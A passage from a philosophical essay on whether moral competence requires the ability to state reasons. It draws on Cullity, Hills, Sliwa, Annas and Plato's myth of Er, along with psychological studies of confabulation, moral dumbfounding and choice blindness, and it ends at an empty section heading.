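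Cullity is willing to let his critics reserve the phrase "responding to a reason" for people who consciously believe that they have one, because he is interested in which kinds of sensitivity are good. He leaves open the harder question of what it takes for a situation to seem to someone to contain a reason. His account depends heavily on the answer, because this seeming distinguishes Huck from a boy with a blind urge to help. Without an answer, we have to judge mainly by how flexibly a person behaves, and a sufficiently complicated urge might produce the same behaviour.

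People who can't state their reasons have less assurance of being right. Cullity cites psychological studies in which plainly irrelevant factors influenced people's moral judgments, so a strong feeling that something is wrong isn't proof that it is. Someone who can say what makes her judgment correct has better grounds for trusting it. But Cullity thinks that a good person who loses an argument to a clever and unscrupulous one may do better to distrust her own skill in argument than to trust his moral sense. Cullity also holds that we owe explanations to the people our actions affect, which is a separate reason for wanting to be articulate.

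### People who hid Jews from the Nazis

Cullity's most striking examples are people who risked their lives to rescue Jews during the Holocaust. When researchers interviewed some of them decades later, they had little to say about why they had done it. Margot, a rescuer of German and Dutch background, told the political scientist Kristen Monroe that she didn't know why, and added, "It's pretty near impossible not to help."

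Such people were surely capable of understanding and naming their reason, which was the simple one that others would die without help. Cullity suggests that they had this competence but seemed unable to use it when asked. He finds this admirable because it indicates that their attention was on the people in danger. They didn't have to talk themselves into helping, and it hadn't occurred to them that helping needed a justification. He doesn't think that a more articulate rescuer, such as the Swedish diplomat Raoul Wallenberg, was any worse.

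A few interviews can't show how common this was, and there are other explanations for the short answers. A rescuer might avoid the subject out of modesty, or think the reason too obvious to mention, as the German nursery children may have done when they said only "She stole." But neither explanation supports the view that moral competence includes giving reasons. Whatever kept Margot from explaining herself, her conduct is much better evidence of her moral competence than a good explanation would have been. An interviewer who ranked her and her neighbours in 1938 by how well they talked about duty to strangers might have placed her near the bottom.

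The rescuers are weaker evidence against the least demanding requirement, since Margot would surely have agreed if someone had suggested that she acted because people would otherwise have been killed.

### Whether animals act for moral reasons

If people can respond to moral reasons without stating them, perhaps creatures that can't state anything can do so too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment by Sato and colleagues in which rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment of water. Rats that had been in the water themselves were quicker to learn this. When rats could either free the companion or get food, they tended to free the companion first.

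The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that such an animal may be acting for a moral reason. On his view, a rat catches its companion's distress, as people catch a yawn, and this gives it an urge to help. If this mechanism reliably responds to distress in others and reliably leads to help, the rat helps because its companion is suffering. Suffering is bad, so the rat is responding to something that matters morally, though it makes no judgment about it. Rowlands calls such a creature a moral subject, meaning that it can have good or bad motives but that we shouldn't praise or blame it for them.

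Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, disagrees. She holds that the essence of morality is "the ability to form and act on judgments of what we ought to do". This requires what she calls normative self-government, the capacity to stand back from a motive and ask whether one should act on it. A rat with an urge to open a door can't ask itself that. Korsgaard can accept that the rat is kind in some sense, because for her morality is about obligation and not just kindness.

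Rowlands attacks an argument often used to support views like hers. According to this argument, a creature that can't examine its motives can't control them, and it makes no sense to say that a creature ought to resist a motive it can't control. Rowlands replies that examining a motive doesn't explain control. If we wonder how an animal controls its urges, we can equally wonder how a person controls her thoughts about her urges, and adding thoughts about those thoughts wouldn't help. This reply resembles Ryle's regress and has a similar limit. It shows that reflection can't be the source of all control, but people who reflect may still have more control than creatures that don't.

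The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two other replies to Korsgaard. The first is that her standard may exclude young children, many adults, and people we admire for rushing to save someone without stopping to think. The second is that Kantians may be confusing two questions. Even if reflection justifies moral claims, it doesn't follow that a creature must reflect to have moral motives.

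Cullity's conditions help show what is uncertain about the rat. It is plainly sensitive to its companion's distress, but it may open the door only to stop a noise that upsets it. Researchers have raised a similar doubt about monkeys that went hungry rather than take food when doing so gave another monkey an electric shock. One could test this by giving the rat a way to escape out of earshot. A rat that only wanted relief would leave, so one that stayed to open the door would seem to care about its companion. Even then, we wouldn't know whether it met the second condition, that it must seem to the rat that there is a reason to help.

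The primatologist Frans de Waal did much to persuade people that apes feel empathy, but he was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being because he saw little evidence that animals judge conduct that doesn't affect them. Three-year-olds readily judge such conduct, for example when a puppet plays a game wrongly, but the rule they enforce may have no point. If Rowlands is right, the rat helps for a good reason but enforces no rules, so neither it nor the child has everything we expect of a morally competent adult.

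Huck can reflect on his motives, as Korsgaard requires. He asks whether he should give in to his reluctance to betray Jim, and concludes that he should turn Jim in. Reflecting on one's motives therefore doesn't guarantee that one will act better, and a rat couldn't have made Huck's mistake. But it also couldn't have grown up thinking that slavery was right and later come to see that it was wrong, as Twain did.

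## Whether moral understanding requires explanation

At ten, Twain thought a killing was "somehow wrong" but couldn't explain why. He may have lacked moral understanding, which is a grasp of why an action is right or wrong and not only that it is. Or he may have understood why the killing was wrong but been unable to put it into words. Some philosophers hold that moral competence requires moral understanding, and some of them add that a person who can't explain why an action is right or wrong doesn't understand why. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

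### Why a verdict is not enough

Suppose Leo is selling his car and tells a buyer that it has never been in a crash, although it has. Priya's grandmother, whom Priya trusts with good reason, tells her that this lie is wrong. Priya now knows that it is wrong, but she doesn't know why. It might be wrong because Leo said something false, because he made money by it, or because the buyer was relying on him. Each of these explanations implies that Leo acted wrongly, but they have different implications for many other people's conduct. So if Priya comes across another lie next week, she won't be able to tell from what she knows whether that one is wrong too.

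The strongest argument that moral competence requires understanding why acts are right or wrong is that a competent person has to judge cases nobody has told her about. A verdict on one case doesn't contain the information she needs to judge the next. A long list of verdicts helps more, but anyone who extends it correctly has already grasped, in some form, what the cases have in common.

Priya could ask her grandmother every time, but she would have to notice when to ask and know which facts to mention. She would also have to choose a good adviser. Sliwa makes this point about an imaginary woman, Sara, who judges badly by herself but defers to reliable advisers. If Sara can't recognise kindness and good sense in other people, her advisers have them only by luck.

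The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills thinks that a person who defers also falls short in character. A virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (a phrase Altepeter quotes in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*), whereas someone who depends on advice merely has access to one. It doesn't follow that Priya should ignore her grandmother. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2013) grants that testimony gives us at best knowledge, not understanding, but replies that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. If Priya would otherwise help Leo sell the car, she had better take her grandmother's word for it and work out the reason later.

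### Hills's six abilities

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills describes the grasp of why as a set of six abilities. She thinks that each of them is necessary, and suspects that together they are sufficient as long as the verdict and the reason are both correct. Suppose that Priya's grandmother now gives her reason, which is that the buyer is relying on Leo's word to decide whether to buy. If Priya understands, she can do the following:

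1. Follow the explanation. She sees what the buyer's reliance has to do with the lie.
2. Explain it in her own words. "She'd never have paid that much if he'd told her about the crash."
3. Draw the conclusion from the reason. Somebody tells Priya only that a seller is deceiving a buyer about something the buyer is relying on, and she concludes that he is doing wrong.
4. Draw the right conclusion when the facts are similar but not the same. That evening Leo plays poker and says he has nothing, while holding three kings. The other players have agreed to a game in which people bluff, so nobody is relying on his word, and Priya sees nothing wrong with the lie.
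5. Supply the reason when she has only the conclusion. Told that Leo's lie about the car was wrong, she picks out the buyer's reliance from everything else that was true of the sale.
6. Supply the reason in the similar case. Told that the lie at poker was all right, she says that the others had agreed to be bluffed.

Someone who has learned only that Leo's lie was wrong may have concluded that lying is wrong, in which case she will condemn the bluff in poker. She will also see nothing wrong when Leo says nothing false but parks the car with its dented side against a hedge, even though the buyer is still relying on him and he is still misleading her. A tester needs both cases, because a lenient person will judge the bluff correctly without understanding anything, and a strict person will likewise judge the parked car correctly.

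Priya could pass both tests in silence. If she laughs at the bluff, and on the day of the sale leads the buyer round to the hedge, her actions show the third and fourth abilities. The argument from new cases supports these two because she uses them to carry her judgment from one case to another. It also gives some support to the fifth, because when her grandmother offers a bare verdict, Priya has to find the reason for it before she can extend the verdict to other cases. But she can find that reason by noticing the right thing, without putting it into words. The argument gives no support to the second ability, explaining in her own words.

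Hills could reply that anyone who draws the right distinctions across many cases will normally have something to say about them. That is probably true of most people, but it shows only that the ability to explain is good evidence of understanding. Hills makes the stronger claim that understanding requires this ability.

### Knowing more, or knowing differently

Hills also holds that understanding is a different state of mind from knowledge. In her example, Mary has thought about vegetarianism for a long time and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. Hills says that Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, since she has no idea what to think about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions.

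In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa agrees that Eleanor is worse off than Mary, but thinks this is only because she knows less. Mary knows about the crowded stalls, the mothers separated from their young and the fear on the way to slaughter. The words "farming is cruel" convey little of this to somebody who can't picture it. Similarly, if a doctor and a layperson hear that a friend has died of small-cell lung cancer, the doctor learns more from the sentence.

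On this view a person can get understanding from testimony, if she gets enough of it or already knows enough. Samir dislikes his best friend's new boyfriend and can't decide whether to say so. He sees everything that matters, including his friend's happiness and the risk to the friendship, but doesn't know how to weigh these things. Someone whose judgment he trusts tells him that his friend's happiness matters more. Sliwa thinks that Samir then understands why he should speak, although he needed someone else to draw the conclusion.

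One objection is that a mathematics student can accept every step of a proof on his teacher's word and still not see why the theorem follows, so it seems that no amount of assent adds up to understanding. Sliwa replies that accepting a sentence as true isn't the same as knowing what it says. This reply is less convincing for a student who understands each sentence but can't see how they fit together. Sliwa can still say that he lacks knowledge of how they fit together, and Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, similarly argues that grasping why something is so is a way of knowing it. But then knowledge includes everything Hills meant by grasping, and little of the disagreement remains. Both sides accept that Eleanor can't deal with the fish, which matters more for a theory of competence than what we call her condition.

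### Julie, who cannot explain

The disagreement that matters is about whether moral understanding requires the ability to explain. Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to acquire moral knowledge, by whatever means, and uses the example of Julie to show that someone can have this ability without being able to explain why her actions are right. Julie is honest and kind, and she always does the right thing because she responds to what matters in each situation. When people ask her why, she shrugs and says, "it's just the right thing to do." Tom said nearly the same thing about the wallet, but we would have to find out what he was responding to, whereas Sliwa stipulates it for Julie.

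A critic may answer that a person with real moral understanding can advise others, and that Julie can't. Sliwa replies that Julie's friends can learn from her example, or by imagining what she would do. Sliwa also replies that if a friend is dreading a family party because of a quarrelsome relative, Julie can ask who else will be there and how these quarrels usually go, until the friend sees what to do. This second reply concedes more than Sliwa seems to intend, because Julie puts a relevant fact into words when she asks who else will be there. She can't produce an explanation on demand, but she is quite close to having Hills's fifth ability, and much more articulate than someone who could say nothing about the situation.

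Sliwa also quotes George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. On the way to the gallows, the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell suddenly saw what was wrong with cutting short a life in full course. He didn't reason his way to this, so understanding can begin without reasoning. But Orwell is a poor example of someone who can't explain what he understands, since he went on to explain it very well.

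A better example, which Sliwa mentions in passing, is a victim of stalking before the word came into common use in the early 1990s. She might have known very well that someone was wronging her, and how, but been unable to explain it to the police. This was partly because there was no convenient word for it, and it would be strange if her understanding had improved just because the word became common.

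Sliwa's definition may be too broad, however. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* notes that on her account a gut feeling that something is wrong counts as moral understanding. A man who feels uneasy about a colleague's joke, and can't tell whether it was the subject, the timing or the person it was aimed at, may well know that the joke was wrong, but it is hard to see how he understands why. He seems to fail Sliwa's own test, which is whether someone knows enough about why the action is wrong.

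The definition also excludes Huck, who can't know that he is doing right when he believes he is doing wrong. Dishaw's *The Object of Moral Understanding* offers an account that could include him. Philosophers usually assume that moral understanding means understanding why an explicitly moral statement is true, for example that an action is wrong. Dishaw suggests that a person can also understand how a fact supports an action. Huck might then understand how Jim's being a person counts against handing him over, while denying that handing him over would be wrong.

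Sliwa does think reasoning matters. She calls skill in giving explanations excellent evidence of moral understanding, and she says careful reflection may be the only way to answer some questions, such as how many refugees a town should take in. A person who is bad at such reflection has a limited moral understanding, though in other matters her sensitivity to people may make up for it. Julie, for example, may be an excellent neighbour but a poor member of the town council.

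### Virtue as a skill

Outside morality, many people do something well but can't explain how. If virtue is a kind of skill, they may show us whether a virtuous person has to be able to explain his or her conduct.

Julia Annas, who has done the most to revive the ancient comparison between virtue and skill, thinks they show no such thing. Stichter (2007), in *Ethical Expertise*, sets out the three conditions Annas takes from Socrates. A genuine skill must be teachable, and the expert must grasp principles that unify the whole field and be able to explain and justify her decisions by them. Someone who has picked up an ability by trying it, or by watching others, has only what Socrates called a knack. Annas's example is a man who says he learned plumbing just by watching old Joe.

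In a passage that MacIver (2021) quotes on his blog, Annas argues that a learner in virtue must understand what she is doing if she is to do it for herself and improve, instead of "coming out with predictable repetition". Annas thinks this understanding comes from giving and receiving reasons. She sees the learner as being in the same position as an apprentice in a trade. Suppose that Joe has always fitted a certain valve on the left. His apprentice can't tell by watching whether the water flow requires this or Joe is just left-handed, so when he meets a boiler with a wall on its left, he won't know what he may change. According to Stonestreet's review of Annas's 2011 book, *Intelligent Virtue*, an expert can give her reasons afterwards and needn't go through them as she acts, so Ryle's regress doesn't threaten this view.

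The apprentice has to find out what the position of the valve depends on. Joe could tell him, but the apprentice could also learn it by watching Joe fit twenty different boilers, or by seeing Joe's right-handed partner put the valve on the left as well. So the example supports Annas only if reasons are the best way for a learner to find out what matters, which would need to be tested. MacIver also says that Annas's view explains why she thinks people with Down's syndrome can't be virtuous, and many readers will take that as a reason to give up the requirement.

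The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe skill differently. In their account, beginners follow rules, and people with talent and long experience stop relying on them. An expert sees what to do and does it, often without being able to say how she knew. Stichter accepts this account and applies it to virtue. He argues that Annas has taken one side of an ancient Greek dispute in which Plato thought that skill rests on principles and the rhetorician Isocrates thought it comes mostly from talent and experience. Stichter reads Aristotle as siding with Isocrates and concludes that we can model virtue on skill without requiring virtuous people to explain their conduct.

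Annas admits that gardeners can be experts without being able to state the principles they work by, and says that such skills are unlike virtue in this respect. This protects her view from counterexamples, but it also means that the comparison between virtue and skill can't support her view. If some skills require articulacy and others don't, we can't learn from skill in general which kind virtue is. She needs a separate argument about virtue, and Stichter finds one in her work, that a moral agent should reflect on her judgments and look for what unifies them. John McDowell, in *Virtue and Reason*, denies that a moral agent must do this. He thinks that a kind person may see what he does simply as "the thing to do", and that noticing it was kind can be left to a more articulate observer.

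### What experts can explain

To refute Annas, her critics need examples of people whose results show that they are experts but who can't justify what they do. Stichter's best example is a psychiatric nurse with more than fifteen years' experience, whom Patricia Benner interviewed for a study of nursing. The nurse said that when she tells a doctor that a patient is psychotic, she doesn't always know how to "legitimize that statement", but that she is never wrong. The example is awkward for Annas because medicine is the only skill she names as meeting all three of her conditions. But the evidence for the nurse's skill is her own confidence and her reputation among colleagues. A count of how often the patients she called psychotic turned out to be so would be better evidence.

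Chess masters' skill is not in doubt, since we know how many games they win. Stichter cites research, summarised by the philosopher Paul Bloomfield, in which masters often just see the right move and doctors often diagnose automatically. Experts often describe a method afterwards that differs from the one they used, and beginners tend to describe their own methods better.

Most of this apparent evidence against Annas concerns how experts reach their decisions, and experts can justify a decision without knowing how they reached it. A chess master may have no idea how she found a move and still quickly show that it wins a rook. A physician who recognises measles at a glance can point to the spots. The nurse is a more serious counterexample than either because she lacked grounds to give the doctor.

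The same distinction limits the evidence from sport, where players who think about their movements under pressure sometimes do worse. Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, examines this kind of choking as one of the phenomena people cite to show that skilled action doesn't involve reflection. Even if it doesn't, a golfer who plays worse when she thinks about her swing can still explain it afterwards.

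Annas needs evidence that people who deal in reasons cope better with new problems than people who only copy. There is some evidence for this in learners. *Learning By Thinking*, a talk published by Edge, argues that working out why something has happened helps us predict and control what happens next. In 1994, the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues found that schoolchildren who explained each line of a passage about blood circulation to themselves learned more than children who read the passage twice. This supports the developmental claim, although the study tested biology rather than moral learning. It doesn't show that an expert must keep the ability to explain. To show that, Annas would need to compare equally experienced experts, some who can explain their work and some who can't, on problems new to all of them. Stichter complains that she assumes without argument that skills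 of the kind she describes exist. *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue*, which discusses a later book of his, criticizes both sides, calling the Dreyfus model outdated and the ancient theories that Annas relies on speculation.

There is also reason to be careful about extending any of this to morals, where people often may not learn that they judged badly. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that we should trust an expert's intuition only if her field is regular enough to learn and she has had good feedback on her judgments. A chess player finds out within the hour that she has blundered, but someone who humiliates a colleague without meaning to may never find out. Stichter himself says that morality has no success condition as simple as winning a game, and that people disagree about who the moral experts are. He thinks this is partly why people ask for justifications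 much more often in morals than in chess. In his view, these are good reasons to ask, but the answers aren't part of knowing how to act. Still, the same two facts make it harder to tell an expert who can't explain her judgments from someone who is merely confident.

The Dreyfus brothers concede that the traditional picture, in which a person applies principles and reasons things out, is accurate for beginners and for "the expert facing an unfamiliar situation". This is their most important concession, because unfamiliar situations are the main reason for wanting competence.

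### The man who chose a tyranny

Plato ends the *Republic* with a story about a very unfamiliar situation. A soldier named Er dies in battle, comes back to life on his funeral pyre twelve days later, and reports what he saw. Souls who had spent a thousand years being rewarded in heaven or punished under the earth had to choose their next lives from a great number on offer. They drew lots for the order, and a speaker warned whoever chose first to be careful.

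The man with the first lot immediately chose the greatest tyranny he could find. He examined it properly only afterwards, and discovered that he was fated to eat his own children. He wept and blamed chance and the gods. He had come from heaven, having spent his previous life in a well-ordered city, where he was virtuous "by habit without philosophy".

Nobody in that city had ever offered the man absolute power, so he had never had to resist it. His habits suited the city so well that he and everyone who knew him could have mistaken them for justice. Plato is warning about people like Tom, who may be honest only as long as they live among honest people.

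But Plato says the man lacked experience of hardship as well as philosophy. Most of those who chose badly, he says, had come from heaven, while the souls from under the earth, who had suffered and seen others suffer, took their time. Odysseus, who had the last lot, remembered the hardship his ambition had brought him and searched until he found the quiet life of a private citizen, which everybody else had ignored. Nothing in the story suggests that he had studied philosophy, and wider experience was enough for him, as it would be for an apprentice who had seen enough boilers.

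Plato answers that most souls exchange good lives for bad ones and bad for good, because hardship makes people careful and comfort makes them careless. A soul that chooses well because it has suffered earns a thousand years in heaven, then comes back as unprepared as the man who chose the tyranny. Good fortune can therefore undo what experience teaches, whereas someone who pursues philosophy soundly in each life can expect to do well in this world and the next. Plato makes the same argument in the *Meno*, where he says that opinions run away unless we tie them down with reasons.

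The point is fair for one kind of experience, but a man who has learned from suffering to avoid ambition has learned little about flattery. Someone who knew that tyranny is bad because of what a tyrant does to other people and to himself could recognise the same fault in a life that didn't look like a tyranny at all. The man with the first lot may have lacked this ability, which is Hills's fourth. He is less likely to have lacked the words, since in a well-ordered city he must have heard many times why tyrants are wicked, and he could probably have repeated it. He would also have done much better if he had read to the end before choosing.

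To separate reasons from experience, we would have to give the same choice to a sheltered person who understands why tyranny is bad and a man who has suffered under a tyrant but can't say what was wrong with the tyrant's rule. Plato describes several souls choosing their lives, including a singer, an athlete and a buffoon, but he never shows a philosopher making this choice. Developers of language models can run something like this comparison by training one model on explanations and another on more varied examples.

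## When people's stated reasons are not what moved them

The man who chose a tyranny could probably have condemned tyrants sincerely, so anyone who predicted his choice from his words would have been badly wrong. Psychologists have tested for a related failing, confabulation, in which a person sincerely gives a reason that did not move him. If people often do this, a fluent justification is weaker evidence of moral competence than it seems.

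### Stockings and bystanders

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked why they had chosen their pair, nobody mentioned its position. When he asked whether the position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

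Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some of the shoppers may have suspected the truth and not wanted to look silly. That is less likely in another of their studies, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "Name a detergent." Learning pairs such as "ocean-moon" doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others more students reported one than the pairs could have affected.

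Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own responses by working out what would plausibly have caused them, as they would for a stranger. In one of their studies, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's filthy crib. The two groups found the passage about equally moving, with no detectable difference, but 86% of those who had read the description said that it had added to the effect. Those who hadn't read it predicted much the same, so the first group's reports about their own feelings were no more accurate than guesses.

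If this is right, people will report the real cause correctly when it is obvious and plausible, as the owner's need often is when somebody returns a wallet. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. Critics who reanalysed a related study found clear evidence that people did know what had influenced them.

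The most important example for morality comes from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. In one, people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, and the more of them there were, the less likely each was to help. The researchers asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and the subjects always said no.

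The philosopher Constantine Sandis thinks that psychologists who draw sceptical conclusions from such experiments confuse the reasons for which people act with other causes of their actions. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (2015), he argues that people often know which consideration they acted on but not why it struck them as a good one. On this view, a shopper who chose the right-hand stockings because they seemed the softest was correct about her reason, and the stockings' position only explains why they seemed the softest. But this defence works only if they seemed the softest before the interviewer asked her to explain her choice. If she thought of softness afterwards, it can't have moved her, and we can't tell from the experiment which happened.

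Sandis's distinction also leaves a problem for anyone who treats accurate reports as evidence of competence. A man who overhears a seizure and stays in his chair may say truthfully that it didn't sound serious. But the reason it didn't sound serious may be that he knew four other people could hear it too. In that case he has reported his reason correctly, but he still takes a seizure less seriously when others are present. A competent person must find the right things serious, and we can't learn whether he does by asking him what seemed serious.

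### Keeping a verdict after losing the reasons

Shoppers who can't explain a choice correctly usually explain it anyway, but in the best-known experiment on moral reasons, people ran out of explanations. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. Lund University issued it as a departmental report, and it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The most famous story used in the interviews is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who have sex once while on holiday together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

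Most students said this was wrong. The interviewer then played devil's advocate, answering their reasons with facts from the story. For instance, if a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the contraception. The proportion who thought Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong rose only from 20% to 32%. Many of the others eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt told Sommers (2005) that some looked flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calm about having no reason. He concluded that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes.

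Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students didn't believe the story and so still had reasons. They asked 24 other students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to it.

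The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students. Of the 21 who condemned Julie and Mark, 19 heard the devil's advocate, and none of those 19 changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out this kind of conflict to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody would be harmed. The interviewer had stopped them from giving their reasons without changing what they believed.

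The philosopher Daniel Jacobson goes further, arguing that there are good reasons to condemn Julie and Mark even if everything turns out well, because what they did was risky. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, quotes him calling it "reckless and licentious". Royzman and colleagues compare it to drunk driving, which we can reasonably condemn even when the driver gets home safely. Jacobson thinks that students who seem dumbfounded have just given up arguing with somebody in authority.

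But a good reason for a verdict may not be what produced it. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark purely out of disgust may be right that they were reckless, even though their recklessness played no part in the verdict. In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tested this with 53 students. Those who doubted that the relationship would survive unharmed were much more likely to condemn the pair, and once the researchers accounted for these doubts, disgust no longer predicted the verdict. This supports Jacobson, although the researchers grant that some people may expect harm because they have already decided that the act is wrong.

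They also used this study to estimate how common real dumbfounding is. Only 14 of the 53 students accepted both that nobody was harmed and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned Julie and Mark. In interviews, one said he had only been reporting what most people think, one withdrew her verdict, and one gave up the principle about harm. That left one student who kept a verdict he had no reason for.

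The researchers count this as one case in 53, or about 2%. But the other 39 students had reasons by the study's own definition, so none of them could have counted as dumbfounded. A fairer count is one of the remaining 14, or four of the 14 before the interviewer pressed them to be consistent. Fourteen students are too few to establish how common dumbfounding is.

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues repeated the interview with four stories. People admitted having no reason in 17% of cases and gave only a bare declaration, such as "it's just wrong", in 9%. When people answered on a computer without an interviewer, between 16% and 20% still chose an admission that they had no reason, so pressure from an interviewer can't be the whole explanation.

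In their later paper, McHugh and colleagues object that agreeing with a reason somebody offers doesn't show that one's verdict rests on it. They therefore excluded from the count of possibly dumbfounded people only those who had both mentioned a reason unprompted and endorsed it. In a second study, they also checked whether people applied the idea of harm consistently in other situations. Few people met all three conditions, and dumbfounding reappeared.

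Asking people to state their reason is a poor test of whether they have one, because people can be guided by reasons they can't put into words. Consistency is a better test because people can pass it without explaining anything. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark's incest only because it put their relationship at risk should also disapprove of a brother and sister who start a risky business together, and few people would.

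### Three principles, two of them hard to defend

An interview about a single verdict can't establish what the verdict depended on. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, got round this by giving 332 people online pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a moving boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people further along the track. The researchers compared this with three other stories:

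- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't. If people judge Evan more harshly, they treat harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions.
- Frank pushes the man off with his hands. If people judge Frank more harshly than Evan, they treat harm through physical contact as worse.
- Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar onto a side track, and this also happens to drop a man in front of it. If people judge Evan more harshly than Dennis, they treat harm as worse when it is the means to a goal than when it is a foreseen side effect.

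People rated each story on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed reliably in the direction the principle predicted. The researchers then showed people pairs they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to justify the difference. To count as adequate, a justification only had to point to a difference between the stories that fitted the person's ratings. The table shows what 526 justifications contained.

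| Principle behind the ratings | Adequate justification | Unsure how to justify | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact is worse than no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Most people could state the principle about actions, but when their ratings had followed the principle about means, fewer than a third gave an adequate justification. Others said that they must have pressed the wrong button, or relied on facts that weren't in the story. In four of the six pairs of stories that tested this principle, the average ratings differed by no more than 0.3 of a point, so some people may have rated the two stories differently by accident and had nothing to explain. But Cushman and colleagues found that the size of the differences didn't account for the result.

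The people who couldn't state the principle about means may not have been using a moral principle at all. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects also affects people's nonmoral judgments, and that this explains at least part of its effect on their moral judgments. Perhaps people think Evan dropped the man more deliberately than Dennis did, and blame him for that.

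An adequate justification also doesn't prove that the person had the principle in mind while judging. Someone might compare the two stories, notice that Evan acted and Jeff didn't, and give that as her reason. Cushman and colleagues point out that their method is therefore better at showing that people did not reason consciously than at showing that they did. The method also requires little justification. Someone who says that Evan acted and Jeff only let something happen has given an adequate answer, but might be as dumbfounded as Haidt's students if asked why that matters.

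### Defending an answer one never gave

People in all of these experiments explained judgments they had really made, whereas *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which people were asked to explain judgments they hadn't made. The researchers asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate how far they agreed with twelve moral statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about topical issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail. The survey was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When people turned the page, a slip with some of the statements stuck to the glue and came away, revealing reversed versions underneath. Somebody who had agreed that monitoring should be permitted now seemed to have agreed that it should be forbidden.

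The researchers then asked people to read out some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones, and explain them. People missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. About half argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

Some people may have accepted a reversed answer out of politeness, or because they assumed they had misread the statement, but this doesn't explain why so many argued for it with conviction. A more charitable explanation is that they could see good arguments on both sides. Clara, who in the example of Lind's test rated the better argument highly whichever side it supported, might defend a reversed answer very well, and nobody would think less of her moral competence. But someone listening to her would learn nothing about her original view.

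The experiment also concerned opinions that people had just marked on a form, and some participants may not have had firm views. It would be much harder to persuade Marta that she had kept the wallet and then get her to explain why.

### Silence and fluency

People who fail to give a reason may still have been moved by one. The people who judged Evan more harshly than Dennis were responding to a difference between the stories, even if they couldn't say what it was. Royzman's students had reasons they had stopped mentioning. So when Tom falls silent after "That's what you do," his friend can't conclude that the owner's need played no part in what Tom did.

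But his friend can't conclude that it did, either. An unstated influence may be a bad reason, or not a reason at all. Physical contact influenced people who, once they noticed it, decided that it shouldn't have. Tom might have returned the wallet because the photograph on the owner's bus pass reminded him of his sister. If so, he might not have returned it to someone whose face was less familiar.

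Giving a good reason doesn't show that the reason moved the person. Marta may have said "the owner will need it" because this is the obvious thing to say about a returned wallet, when she was hoping to impress her friend. She could be as sincere as the students who said they thought of Tide because their mothers used it. Her answer shows that she knows a good reason, and if competence includes being able to state one, she has that part of it. It is weaker evidence that she will return a wallet when nobody is there to be impressed. A language model's explanation can likewise differ from whatever produced its answer.

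How far Marta's answer can be trusted also depends on what else could have moved her. People in the experiments gave the wrong reasons because they were influenced by things they had no cause to suspect, such as the position of a pair of stockings. If Marta found the wallet alone and told nobody for a year, she had no obvious motive other than the owner's need, and her friend has little reason to doubt her.

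### What a late reason can still do

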